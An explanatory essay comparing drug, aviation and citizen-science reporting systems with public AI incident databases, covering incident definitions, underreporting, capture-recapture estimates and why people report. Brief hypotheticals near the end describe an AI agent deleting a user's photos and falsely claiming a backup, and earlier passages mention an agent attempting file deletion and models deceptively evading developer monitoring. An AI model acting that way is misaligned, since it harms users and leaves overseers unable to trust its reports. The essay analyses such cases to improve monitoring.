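# What volunteer reporting systems teach about crowdsourced AI incident monitoring

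## Volunteer reporting systems and AI incident databases

Volunteer reporting systems collect accounts or observations from people who are not obliged to give them. A nurse who suspects that a new tablet caused a patient's rash can tell a medicines regulator. A pilot who lined up with the wrong runway and noticed in time can tell NASA, and a birdwatcher can submit a list of the birds seen that morning. Regulators and scientists want such reports because planned studies miss a lot. For example, a drug trial with 3,000 patients will usually contain no cases of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000.

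Since 2019 several groups have built public databases of artificial intelligence (AI) incidents, meaning events in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), only the European Union, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. So the databases depend on people choosing to report what they notice, as reporting systems in medicine, aviation and citizen science have for decades.

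### Drugs, aircraft, birds and galaxies

In medicine, volunteer reporting is usually called spontaneous reporting. Health workers, patients or companies report suspected drug reactions without being asked about the particular patient. The United Kingdom began its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects. Doctors, pharmacists, nurses and patients send a form to the country's medicines regulator, the MHRA. A usable report needs only a patient, a suspected drug, a suspected reaction and a reporter whom the regulator can contact. The scheme deliberately does not require reporters to show that the drug caused the reaction, because a single doctor can rarely prove this from one case.

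The American counterpart is the Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Doctors and patients there also report voluntarily, either to the agency or to the drug's manufacturer. Manufacturers must forward the reports they receive, and most FAERS reports arrive this way. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, takes reports from national agencies rather than individuals. The agencies send them to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which now holds tens of millions. The same rash in Leeds can therefore appear in the Yellow Card data, in VigiBase, and in FAERS if the manufacturer also sells the drug in the United States.

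NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, following an airliner crash near Washington in 1974. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics describe in their own words something that went wrong or almost did, such as a misheard altitude or a runway entered without clearance. The reports go to NASA rather than to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish the reporters. Reporters also have some legal protection. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove names and combine accounts of the same event. NASA warns that ASRS reports cannot show the total frequency of a problem or a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes in comparing AI databases with older ones.

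eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and the National Audubon Society launched in 2002, collects something different. A birdwatcher submits a checklist of the species seen, with counts, and also enters the place, the starting time, how long the outing lasted and how far the party walked. The form then asks whether the list includes every species that the observer could identify. If the answer is yes, a missing species carries information: somebody looked for two hours and did not find it. The Cornell Lab receives the lists and shares the data with researchers.

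Zooniverse volunteers work on material that a research team supplies, rather than finding it themselves. The platform grew out of Galaxy Zoo, a 2007 project in which astronomers asked the public to sort pictures of about 900,000 galaxies by shape, and its projects now range from camera-trap photographs to old ships' logs. It shows each item to several people who cannot see one another's answers, then sends the team all of their answers.

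These arrangements differ in what a reader can work out from the data. A drug or aviation report is one witness's account of a rare event that nobody can observe again. The form doesn't record the thousands of patients who took the same drug without trouble or the flights that landed normally, so ten reports might mean that a drug is dangerous or only that many people take it. eBird's volunteers record uneventful hours as well as rare birds, so a researcher can divide sightings by effort, though this is still imperfect because people go birdwatching where it is pleasant to do so. On Zooniverse, twenty people can look at the same photograph, and the share who disagree gives an idea of how far to trust any one of them.

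AI incident monitoring could in principle borrow from all of these. Twenty people can review a saved chatbot conversation just as they can a photograph, and the company that runs the chatbot knows how many conversations took place. But the public AI databases work mostly from news articles, so they most resemble drug and aviation reporting, with a journalist between the witness and the database.

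### Three databases of AI incidents

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is the oldest of the three main collections. It began in June 2019 as a private project about the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource, independent of government and industry, according to the page *AIAAIC Repository* in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Its editors curate it by hand, and each entry has a narrative summary and links to the original sources.

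The AI Incident Database (AIID) followed in November 2020. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, introduced it in *When AI Systems Fail*, saying that AI practitioners had no central place to learn about past failures. The founders had aviation in mind but knew that AI lacked the compulsory reporting of accidents and incidents that American aviation has, so they built on events notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the result as representative of "public incidents" only. To collect the first entries, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, started from links that two earlier collectors had assembled and took key words from them for a series of Google searches. Yoon read the promising results on the first three pages, so incidents that Google ranked low were unlikely to be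 included.

AIID has grown steadily since. It held more than 300 incidents after two years. When *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, it held over 750, based on more than 3,000 reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in 2026, and the editors added another 148 between May and July of that year.

The third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), entered its first phase in 2023 and is by far the largest. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. AIM is larger mainly because it finds entries automatically, and the same researchers found many more duplicates in it than in AIID, along with articles about general patterns rather than specific events.

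*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risk, offers a cleaner comparison. It screened AIM's records for actual harm, merged records of the same incident across all three databases, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together accounted for 2,872 of them, and AIM alone for the other 6,129. The study gives no separate figure for AIAAIC, but AIID had fewer than 1,700 incidents by then, so AIAAIC must have supplied at least 1,100 or so that AIID lacked. The two teams of human editors evidently found rather different events, despite having similar aims and sources.

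### From a news article to an entry

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a patient who had agreed to let an AI scribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes, transcribe a visit to a urologist. The notes contained a false claim that the patient used psychedelic mushrooms. By 18 September the AI Incident Database had listed the case as Incident 1695.

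*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out in detail how an article becomes an entry. A contributor first submits the article as a report, with its web address, author, date and full text. An editor then asks whether it describes a specific event, whether some identifiable person or thing suffered harm or nearly did, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editor also searches for an existing entry on the event. If there is one, the article is added to it as a further report, as is any later lawsuit or regulator's finding about the same event. Otherwise the editor writes a new entry: a cautious title (the scribe "reportedly" added the claim), a neutral description of about 500 characters, and fields for who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. AIID records public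 allegations without investigating them, and tries to keep them distinct from established facts.

The guide ranks the sources on which an editor should base a new entry. Court filings, recall notices and other primary documents come first, then independent reporting, then specialised or local sources. A firsthand social-media post comes fourth, acceptable when it is the only direct evidence. The person to whom the thing happened, whose word is the whole substance of a Yellow Card, is thus close to a last resort for AIID. (One project, the Loss of Control Observatory, does go to social media directly.)

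AIID also has fewer volunteers than the word "crowdsourced" suggests. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, or 84%. Most of these people had read an article about an incident and passed it on, though some also set up keyword alerts or ran searches. Yellow Card reporters, by contrast, have usually seen the patient.

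An entry's date and subject can therefore reflect what an editor was reading at the time. One entry from September 2026, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife, is based on a local television story from October 2022. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, similarly attributes a dense cluster of entries from Kosovo to a deliberate search back through the local press, prompted by reports of fake election videos. Atherton warns against treating the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurs there.

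AIM has no contributors of this kind. It gets its articles from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps in use since November 2024. About 1,000 AI-related news events arrive each day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of them get a different label, the event takes that label. Another model writes the title, summary and details from three articles, and compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM to see whether they belong together. The page gives two figures for the number of incidents or hazards that remain each day, about 10 and 30. AIM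 collects articles for only four days after an event, so a story that returns to the news at trial a year later is likely to be recorded as a new event. The OECD was also developing a way for people to submit incidents themselves.

Although the three databases handle incidents differently, they draw on much the same sources. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which pooled AIM, AIID and AIAAIC to study how organisations respond to failures, treats all three as collections of incidents reported in publicly available news media. AIID also takes some court filings, academic papers and posts. Harm that no journalist or court has taken up will mostly be missing from all three databases and from any dataset that combines them.

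### What counts as an incident

AI databases and aviation define "incident" differently. In aviation, an accident involves deaths or substantial damage, and an incident is an event that only raised the risk of an accident. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. AI databases also use "incident" for events that cause harm, such as the burns. They differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

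Suppose a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to ask her mother for money, and a bank clerk talks the mother out of sending it. AIID would count this as an incident because its definition covers alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. AIAAIC would also count it if it became public, since its definition requires a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AIAAIC definition alongside the others.

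The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that actually leads to harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, or property, communities and the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. By that wording, a near miss in which a clerk intervenes before anyone is harmed is a hazard in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), as is a dangerous weakness that nobody has yet exploited. The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts the near miss as an incident and files the unexploited weakness separately, as an "issue". A researcher can therefore find near misses among AIID's incidents but has to pick them out of AIM's hazards, and the two incident counts are not directly comparable because only AIID's includes near misses.

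AIID classes an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the outcome, according to Atherton and McGregor's guide. A robot that thrashes until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its built-in safeguard worked. Errors confined to testing are normally excluded too. ASRS accepts a wider range of reports. A pilot can report a collision alarm that worked as designed, and analysts may learn from it that two flight paths run too close together. Under AIID's rule, an AI agent that tried to delete a company's files but was automatically blocked would probably count as an issue at most. The rule is sensible for a record of harm but less suited to early warning, because a new kind of misbehaviour might first appear in blocked attempts.

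Legal definitions are narrower still, and they also differ on whether near misses count. Sidhu and colleagues read the EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" as resting mainly on realised harm and excluding near misses. Under one clause of California's SB 53, a 2025 law covering developers of the most advanced models, a developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. The clause applies only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. These reports go to a state office, and the law does not require their publication. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted one that includes near misses, as AIID's does.

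### The chain from event to correction

Whatever the definition, several things must happen before a report changes anything. Someone has to notice an event, recognise that it is important and report it. The recipient then has to check the report, merge it with others about the same event and compare the total with the background, which is the number of such reports expected anyway. Finally, someone has to act on the result.

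Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from an event to a database entry as a funnel whose losses compound. If half of the remaining events got past each of the three steps of noticing, recognising and reporting, one in eight would reach the database. Some kinds of event are also more likely to get through than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking customer gets through easily, but a credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never reach the database, because each refused applicant sees only one refusal and nobody sees the pattern.

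Several things had to happen before the false note about psychedelic mushrooms could reach the database. Someone had to notice the false claim in the notes and attribute it to the software, even though a tired doctor can also make mistakes. The patient had to be willing to talk about it, a journalist had to think it worth a story, and a contributor had to find the story and submit it. Merging reports was easy because there was only one article about one event. Comparing the error with a background rate is much harder, because it requires the number of appointments that AI scribes transcribe and a rough estimate of how often human note-takers make similar mistakes. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on use either do not exist or are not public.

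For the last step, AIID has a category called "incident response", which covers concrete actions that someone takes because of an incident, such as an investigation, a correction, compensation or a lawsuit. Editors can add a response to an entry long after the entry first appears.

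## How much goes unreported

Researchers find out how many events a volunteer system misses by comparing its reports with a reference count, a more complete count of the same events from another source. This count can come from hospital records, a disease registry, or staff who telephone every patient. If a hospital's records show 50 cases of a reaction and the regulator received reports of 5, the reporting rate is 10% and underreporting is 90%.

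The reporting system and the reference source often cover different populations, so researchers divide the reporting rate by the reference rate. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) did this in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. VAERS collects reports of suspected vaccine reactions from American health workers, manufacturers and members of the public. The reference count came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination records to the medical records of about nine million people. One condition they studied was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. After the 2009 swine flu vaccine, the Datalink recorded 9 cases in 1,480,135 doses, or 6.08 per million. VAERS received 86 reports for 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million. Dividing 1.33 by 6.08 gives 22%, so nearly four in five cases apparently never reached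 VAERS.

Such an estimate is no more reliable than its reference count. By the same method, VAERS captured an estimated 64% of Guillain-Barré cases after human papillomavirus vaccination, but the Datalink had found only one case in 2.8 million doses, and a second would have cut the figure to 32%. The VAERS count also included people who fell ill more than 42 days after vaccination, whom the Datalink left out. Including them made reporting look more complete than it was.

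### How the share varies

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had checked spontaneous reports of drug reactions against a more intensive search. Across 43 estimates, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the results) of 82% to 98%. At the median, 100 reports imply about 1,700 reactions, but they imply only about 560 if 82% go unreported and 5,000 if 98% do. Even medicine has no standard multiplier for estimating events from reports, so there is none to borrow for AI.

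People report serious reactions more reliably than mild ones, but only up to a point. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which VAERS captured 68% of paralytic polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Hazell and Shakir found that in five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. But in five hospital studies the median for serious reactions was still 95%, and in 19 studies of specific severe reactions to specific drugs it was 85%.

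Mild, familiar drug reactions can go almost entirely unreported. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, telephoned 246 Peruvian patients three times over 60 days to ask about a glaucoma eye drop, and heard of 94 reactions. Over five and a half years, the manufacturer had received 75 spontaneous reports from across Latin America, for 195 million daily doses sold. They calculated that people reported about one reaction in 17,000. The study was small, its authors worked for the manufacturer, and some of the doses sold probably went unused. All 94 reactions from the calls were mild, and most were simple eye irritation. Of the 75 spontaneous reports, 18 were moderate or severe, and a quarter described something that the product leaflet did not mention, compared with 3% of those from the calls.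 Patients and doctors were evidently more likely to report a reaction that surprised them than the stinging they expected. The reports therefore can't be used to count reactions, but this bias is less of a problem for anyone looking for new ones.

Reporting rates can be hard to compare, as two figures for toxic epidermal necrolysis show. In this condition, usually a reaction to a drug, large areas of skin detach and the patient may die. Canada's national reporting programme received 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, compared that number with cases from two other sources. Fourteen burn centres had treated 250 patients, which gives a reporting rate of 10%. Hospital discharge records listed 4,349 admissions under a code that also covers other skin conditions, so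 the researchers had to estimate how many were toxic epidermal necrolysis. Their estimate of 15.5%, or 674 admissions, gives a rate of 4%.

By contrast, Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cite a study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one Australian centre, where staff had submitted reports for 71.6%. That is 18 times the Canadian rate, but the two are hard to compare. The Australian study covered a single centre and a wider group of skin diseases, and Aung and colleagues do not say who received the reports. They also describe an Australian study of 222 episodes of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) to antimicrobial drugs. Staff reported 43.7% of these, but to their own hospitals' systems, which may not have passed the reports on.

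In the municipality of Ho, Ghana, most reports stopped at a local office. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) examined five years of records there and found about 1,230 suspected reactions, of which only 36, or about 3%, had reached the national centre. Another 1,188, from public health programmes such as deworming in schools, were at the municipal health directorate and had never been forwarded. If the directorate had sent them on, Ho would have met the World Health Organization's target of 200 reports per million people in every year of the study. Persuading more witnesses to speak up would do little to fix this kind of loss. AI companies may have a similar backlog, since users' complaints to a chatbot's support desk don't reach any public database.

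### When underreporting distorts comparisons

Reports can still be useful for comparison when most harmful events go unreported. Suppose chatbot A causes 1,000 harmful events in a year and chatbot B causes 500. If users report 10% of each, a database receives 100 reports about A and 50 about B. It misses 90% of the events but still correctly shows that A caused twice as many as B. If A's events rise to 1,500 the next year and users still report 10% of them, its reports rise to 150, which correctly shows a 50% increase.

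If A's users report 5% of events and B's users report 20%, the database receives 50 reports about A and 100 about B, so B ranks above A despite having half as many events. Trends can mislead in the same way. If A's events then fall from 1,000 to 800 while press coverage raises its reporting rate from 5% to 10%, reports rise from 50 to 80, a 60% increase, even though events fell by 20%.

The share of cases reported to VAERS can vary widely. Miller and colleagues found that VAERS captured 13% of anaphylaxis cases after seasonal flu vaccine and 76% after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. If the two vaccines had caused anaphylaxis equally often, the swine flu vaccine would have drawn nearly six times as many reports per dose. The researchers suggest that the campaign to promote reporting during the pandemic may explain the high figure. Reporting also varied among people who received the same vaccine.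 VAERS captured about 55% of Guillain-Barré syndrome cases among men aged 17 to 44 in the American military and 15% among civilian men of the same age, possibly because of the military's own reporting policy.

Mengesha and colleagues rely on the more hopeful half of this argument when they recommend comparing AI harms between two periods rather than estimating the absolute number. Biases that stay the same in both periods cancel out. But they may not stay the same in AI, where press attention and the databases' methods have both changed within a few years. Even a constant reporting rate is little help when events are rare. If 6% of events are reported, ten events are slightly more likely than not to produce no reports.

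### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Where no reference count exists, researchers can sometimes estimate the total from two partial lists. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way ecologists count animals. They tag the fish they catch one day, release them, and see what share of a later catch is tagged.

Suppose one database lists 200 AI incidents, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both. The second database has caught 30 of the first one's 200 incidents, or 15%. If it has caught the same share of all incidents, then its 150 entries are 15% of the total, and the total is 1,000. The usual way to write this is:

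200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Together the two databases hold 320 different incidents (200 + 150 − 30), so by this estimate 680 are in neither. Vaccine researchers have used the same method to estimate how many cases VAERS misses. A 2001 study that Miller and colleagues cite estimated that VAERS had received reports of 47% of cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after rotavirus vaccination.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence in one does not make it more likely to be in the other. The AI databases are not independent, because they draw on much the same news coverage.

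To see what this does to the estimate, suppose that there really were 1,000 incidents but journalists covered only 400 of them. One database picks up half of the covered incidents, which is 200, and the other picks up 150. Even if the two choose quite independently among those 400, they will have about 75 in common, and the formula gives:

200 × 150 / 75 = 400

This is a good estimate of how many incidents made the news, but it omits the 600 that did not, and nothing in the calculation shows that they exist. If contributors to one database also searched the other for entries, the overlap would grow and the estimate would fall further.

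Poor matching has the opposite effect. If editors recognised only 15 of the 30 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would double to 2,000. A capture-recapture study of AI incidents would therefore need careful matching and, above all, a second list that does not depend on journalists, such as complaints to a regulator or a company's support records.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for the AI incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* has already done some of the groundwork by matching incidents across the three main databases. But an estimate from those three alone would mostly measure the number of newsworthy incidents.

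### Reports on AI-enabled medical devices

The closest thing to a pair of lists from different sources covers medical devices that contain AI. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain malfunctions, injuries and deaths to a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database called MAUDE, and health workers may report voluntarily. In Europe, manufacturers publish safety notices when they correct a fault. Ren, Zheng and colleagues searched both sources for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). They found 36 devices only in MAUDE, 25 only in the European notices, 16 in both and 826 in neither.

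Ren and colleagues' figures allow a rough capture-recapture estimate, though they did not make one themselves. The estimate is 52 × 41 / 16, or about 130 devices with a reportable problem, compared with 77 on at least one list. It is unreliable. Devices sold only in the United States could not appear in the European notices, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. Heavily used devices are more likely to appear on both lists, which lowers it. The lists also count devices rather than faults, so a device with one fault counts the same as a device with hundreds.

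The study's recall figures are a more direct check. Of the 903 devices, 43 had been recalled, and 22 of those appeared in neither of the two sources where a researcher would look for a warning. But some manufacturers may have found the fault before any user did, and the researchers searched by manufacturer and device name, which can miss reports that name either one differently.

The reports that reach MAUDE are concentrated in a few products. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The article also says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but the four largest product categories in its table add up to 82%. Babic and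 colleagues warn against concluding that these products are unusually bad. Nobody can tell without figures on how often hospitals and patients use each device, and a manufacturer with many reports may simply be diligent about filing them.

The reports also lack basic details. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. Both reports filed as deaths described deaths with no apparent connection to the device. MAUDE therefore includes some events that do not belong there and omits many that do. Simply dividing the number of reports by a reference count would hide the wrongly included events.

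Some failures would go unreported even if every doctor reported everything they saw. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The program is wrong, but no single patient's result shows it, because even when an 80% estimate is correct, one patient in five won't have the disease. A doctor who finds a triage tool unhelpful may also stop looking at it, and few people would think to report that.

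A reference count for these devices would have to come from studies that follow patients whether or not anyone complains, and there are very few. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues analyzed the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025, as reported by HealthDay (2026). Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and just three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of the wider field, likewise found no estimate of AI-related harm in healthcare based on a count of how often the AI was used.

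### Which other AI harms have a reference count

Underreporting is easiest to measure for crashes of automated vehicles, because researchers can check a news-based database against government records crash by crash, as vaccine researchers check VAERS against medical records. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes above a set severity, and California keeps its own collision records. Mengesha and colleagues treat the federal data as an authoritative count, with 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The federal data do have faults, since two companies may report the same crash and early reports may be incomplete.

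The estimate for harmful chatbot conversations is much rougher. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users who sought support, or failed to discourage them. They started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that explicitly suggest suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied this percentage by estimated user numbers and by the share of poor responses in OpenAI's tests, and assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. The result was about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

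The share of cases that AIID misses cannbe calculated by comparing its 12 entries with the estimated 4 million conversations. The 4 million may be too high, because it applies the share of poor responses that OpenAI measured on especially challenging conversations to all conversations about suicide. The two counts also measure different things. Six of the 12 entries concerned an individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and the rest were safety tests or accounts that combined many cases. Most of the 4 million conversations, if they took place, had no outcome that anyone outside could observe. The comparison does show that AIID cannot be used to estimate how common such conversations are. For harms this private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend user surveys and company data.

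Other harms lack even a rough figure. The same researchers found counts of data breaches at large financial companies, for example, but none that separated out attacks using AI. The OECD acknowledges that AIM probably holds only a subset of the world's AI incidents, and for most kinds of harm nobody can say how large that subset is.

A chatbot company could produce a proper reference count much as the eye-drop researchers did. It would draw a random sample of conversations, have trained reviewers mark the harmful ones, scale the result up to all conversations, and compare it with the number of user complaints. Reviewers would not see what happened after a conversation ended, so the company would still have to contact people to ask about injuries and financial losses.

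## What makes people report

Whether people report an event depends partly on how the report could hurt them, whether they know how to make one, and whether they think it is worth the effort. Aviation has worked hardest to protect the people who report, because pilots who report their own mistakes are often admitting that they broke a rule.

### What a pilot gets for reporting

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes such a mistake in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. On a flight in California, another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Accascina took the instruction as permission to enter and flew through a corner of the airspace. Nothing came of it, but the same garbled instruction could cause a collision another time. Accascina reported the mistake to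 ASRS.

Pilots' safety reports go to NASA, not to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. According to the current circular on the scheme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA concluded that more information would come in if another agency handled the reports and kept the reporters anonymous. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports, and NASA promises not to release anything that might identify the people in them.

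Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy, so the reporter has the only record of who wrote the report. The analysts also delete anything in the account that could identify someone. According to the circular, nobody has breached the scheme's confidentiality under NASA's management.

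The strip becomes useful if the FAA hears about the event from somebody else, such as the controller. The agency can still investigate and find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence or qualifications. The pilot must also have had a clean enforcement record for the previous five years and have proof, in the form of the dated strip, that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the day when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

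Crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA leaves the names on these reports and sends those about crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and those about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. The waiver also does not cover air traffic controllers who belong to a separate reporting programme.

The waiver matters most to pilots who think somebody noticed their mistake. A pilot whose mistake went unnoticed could avoid a penalty by saying nothing, so the promise of confidentiality has to be enough to get that pilot to report. ASRS therefore probably receives reports of a larger share of the mistakes that show up on radar than of those only the crew know about.

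### Why doctors and patients don't report

Doctors who report a drug reaction are usually not admitting fault, yet most reactions go unreported. William Inman, who ran the Yellow Card scheme in its early years, proposed a list of reasons in 1976 and revised it twice. People in the field call these the "seven deadly sins": complacency (the belief that only safe drugs reach the market), diffidence about reporting a mere suspicion, ignorance of what to report and how, indifference, lethargy, financial motives, and fear or guilt.

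Later surveys have found most of these. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of health workers. About a third of the workers did not know how to report a reaction. In the studies that asked about legal liability, an average of 47% agreed that fear of it affects reporting. Some also mentioned the extra work, missing forms, the feeling that one report would make no difference, and never hearing back from the regulator.

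The most damaging belief may be the more conscientious one that health workers must be sure a drug caused a reaction before they report it. In nine of the Ethiopian studies, between 58% and 94% of health workers held this belief. Reporting schemes require only a suspicion, and a doctor who waits for certainty will mostly report reactions that are already well known.

Patients give somewhat different reasons for not reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) covers 13 studies. In ten of them, ignorance was a reason, meaning that patients did not recognise the reaction, or did not know that they could report it or why they should. Between 11% and 73% of patients gave such reasons, depending on the study. Complacency and lethargy each came up in six studies. Other patients thought that reporting was the doctor's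 job, had already recovered, or had seen no action on an earlier report, but fear of punishment was not among the reasons.

*Medication Monitoring in a Nurse-Led Respiratory Outpatient Clinic* (Gabe, Murphy et al., 2014) reports that in a survey of 2,028 adults in Britain, 24% had experienced a drug reaction, but only 9% knew of any way to report one.

People gave all of these reasons to researchers, and "I didn't know" is easier to admit than "I couldn't be bothered". Still, the surveys suggest that protection from punishment would bring in some more reports from doctors and very few from patients.

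### Asking, training and giving something back

People who would never look for a reporting form will often report a problem when asked. Gabe and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which patients volunteered between 1.5% and 5.1% of their drug-related problems to doctors. When a questionnaire asked about specific known reactions, patients reported between 29% and 49%. The lower ends of these ranges represent 5 and 96 problems out of 328.

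A randomised trial tested a checklist at a Welsh clinic for people with chronic lung disease. Nurses saw 54 patients twice and used the checklist with 26 of them at the second visit. It covered 57 questions as well as observations, measurements and laboratory results. The median number of problems recorded per patient rose from 4 to 25 in this group and stayed at 4 in the other. One patient had put shaky hands down to age while taking a high dose of an inhaled drug that can cause tremor.

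However, the checklist group's figure includes problems of any cause, not just drug reactions. The nurses even recorded habits such as adding salt to food. The second visit took an average of 19 minutes with the checklist and 9 without it. Asking brings in events that nobody would have volunteered, but it also brings in much that is unrelated to the drug and requires funding for the extra time.

Training also increases reporting. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, a meta-analysis, pooled five studies that compared trained health workers with control groups. The odds of reporting were 4.7 times as high after training, though results varied widely between studies. Aung and colleagues describe a review that found a 4.4-fold increase from traditional teaching, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 8.19. Because that interval includes 1, which would mean no change, the review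 could not rule out that teaching had no effect.

The effect of training does not last. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, doctors and nurses reported more during such a programme, while a control group hardly changed, but their reports gradually fell back to the earlier trend after it ended. The same article cites a programme for physicians in which reporting declined over 13 months of follow-up. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a steeper fall at a children's hospital, where the medical team received no spontaneous reports twelve months later. *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* reports that face-to-face training of physicians in complementary medicine also had only a temporary effect. A reporting system that relies on training has to keep repeating it. Building a question into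 every appointment avoids relying on people to remember a workshop.

eBird and Zooniverse keep volunteers coming back partly by giving them something at once. When a birdwatcher submits a checklist, eBird adds any new species to a personal life list and updates the totals for the year and the place. The form replaces a notebook that many birders would keep anyway. A Zooniverse volunteer gets another galaxy or another leopard to look at, and can discuss the odd ones with other people on a forum. ASRS offers pilots a little of this through *Callback*, a bulletin that discusses lessons from the reports and that anyone can read. A patient who reports a rash may get no more than an acknowledgement.

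Such rewards also influence what people contribute. Birders can add to their life lists only by seeing a new species, which gives them a reason to chase rare ones. eBird can partly correct for this because birders mark whether each checklist includes every species they could identify. An AI reporting site that rewarded the most shocking chatbot answers would attract reports of shocking answers, and it would need a similar way to measure ordinary use.

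### AI users and outside testers

Most AI users are in the patient's position rather than the pilot's. Suppose an AI agent deletes a folder of family photographs while tidying a laptop, then falsely tells the owner that it made a backup. The owner has broken no rule, so an offer of immunity gives them no reason to report. The owner needs to realise that the false claim is worth reporting and to know where to report it.

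The drug studies suggest that asking users directly would bring in more reports. At the end of a task, the software could ask whether the agent had changed anything the user hadn't mentioned, or had claimed to do something it hadn't done. Some users would raise false alarms, for example because they had forgotten giving permission. But the company could check many of these answers against its log of what the agent did, whereas a nurse has no such record of a patient's headache.

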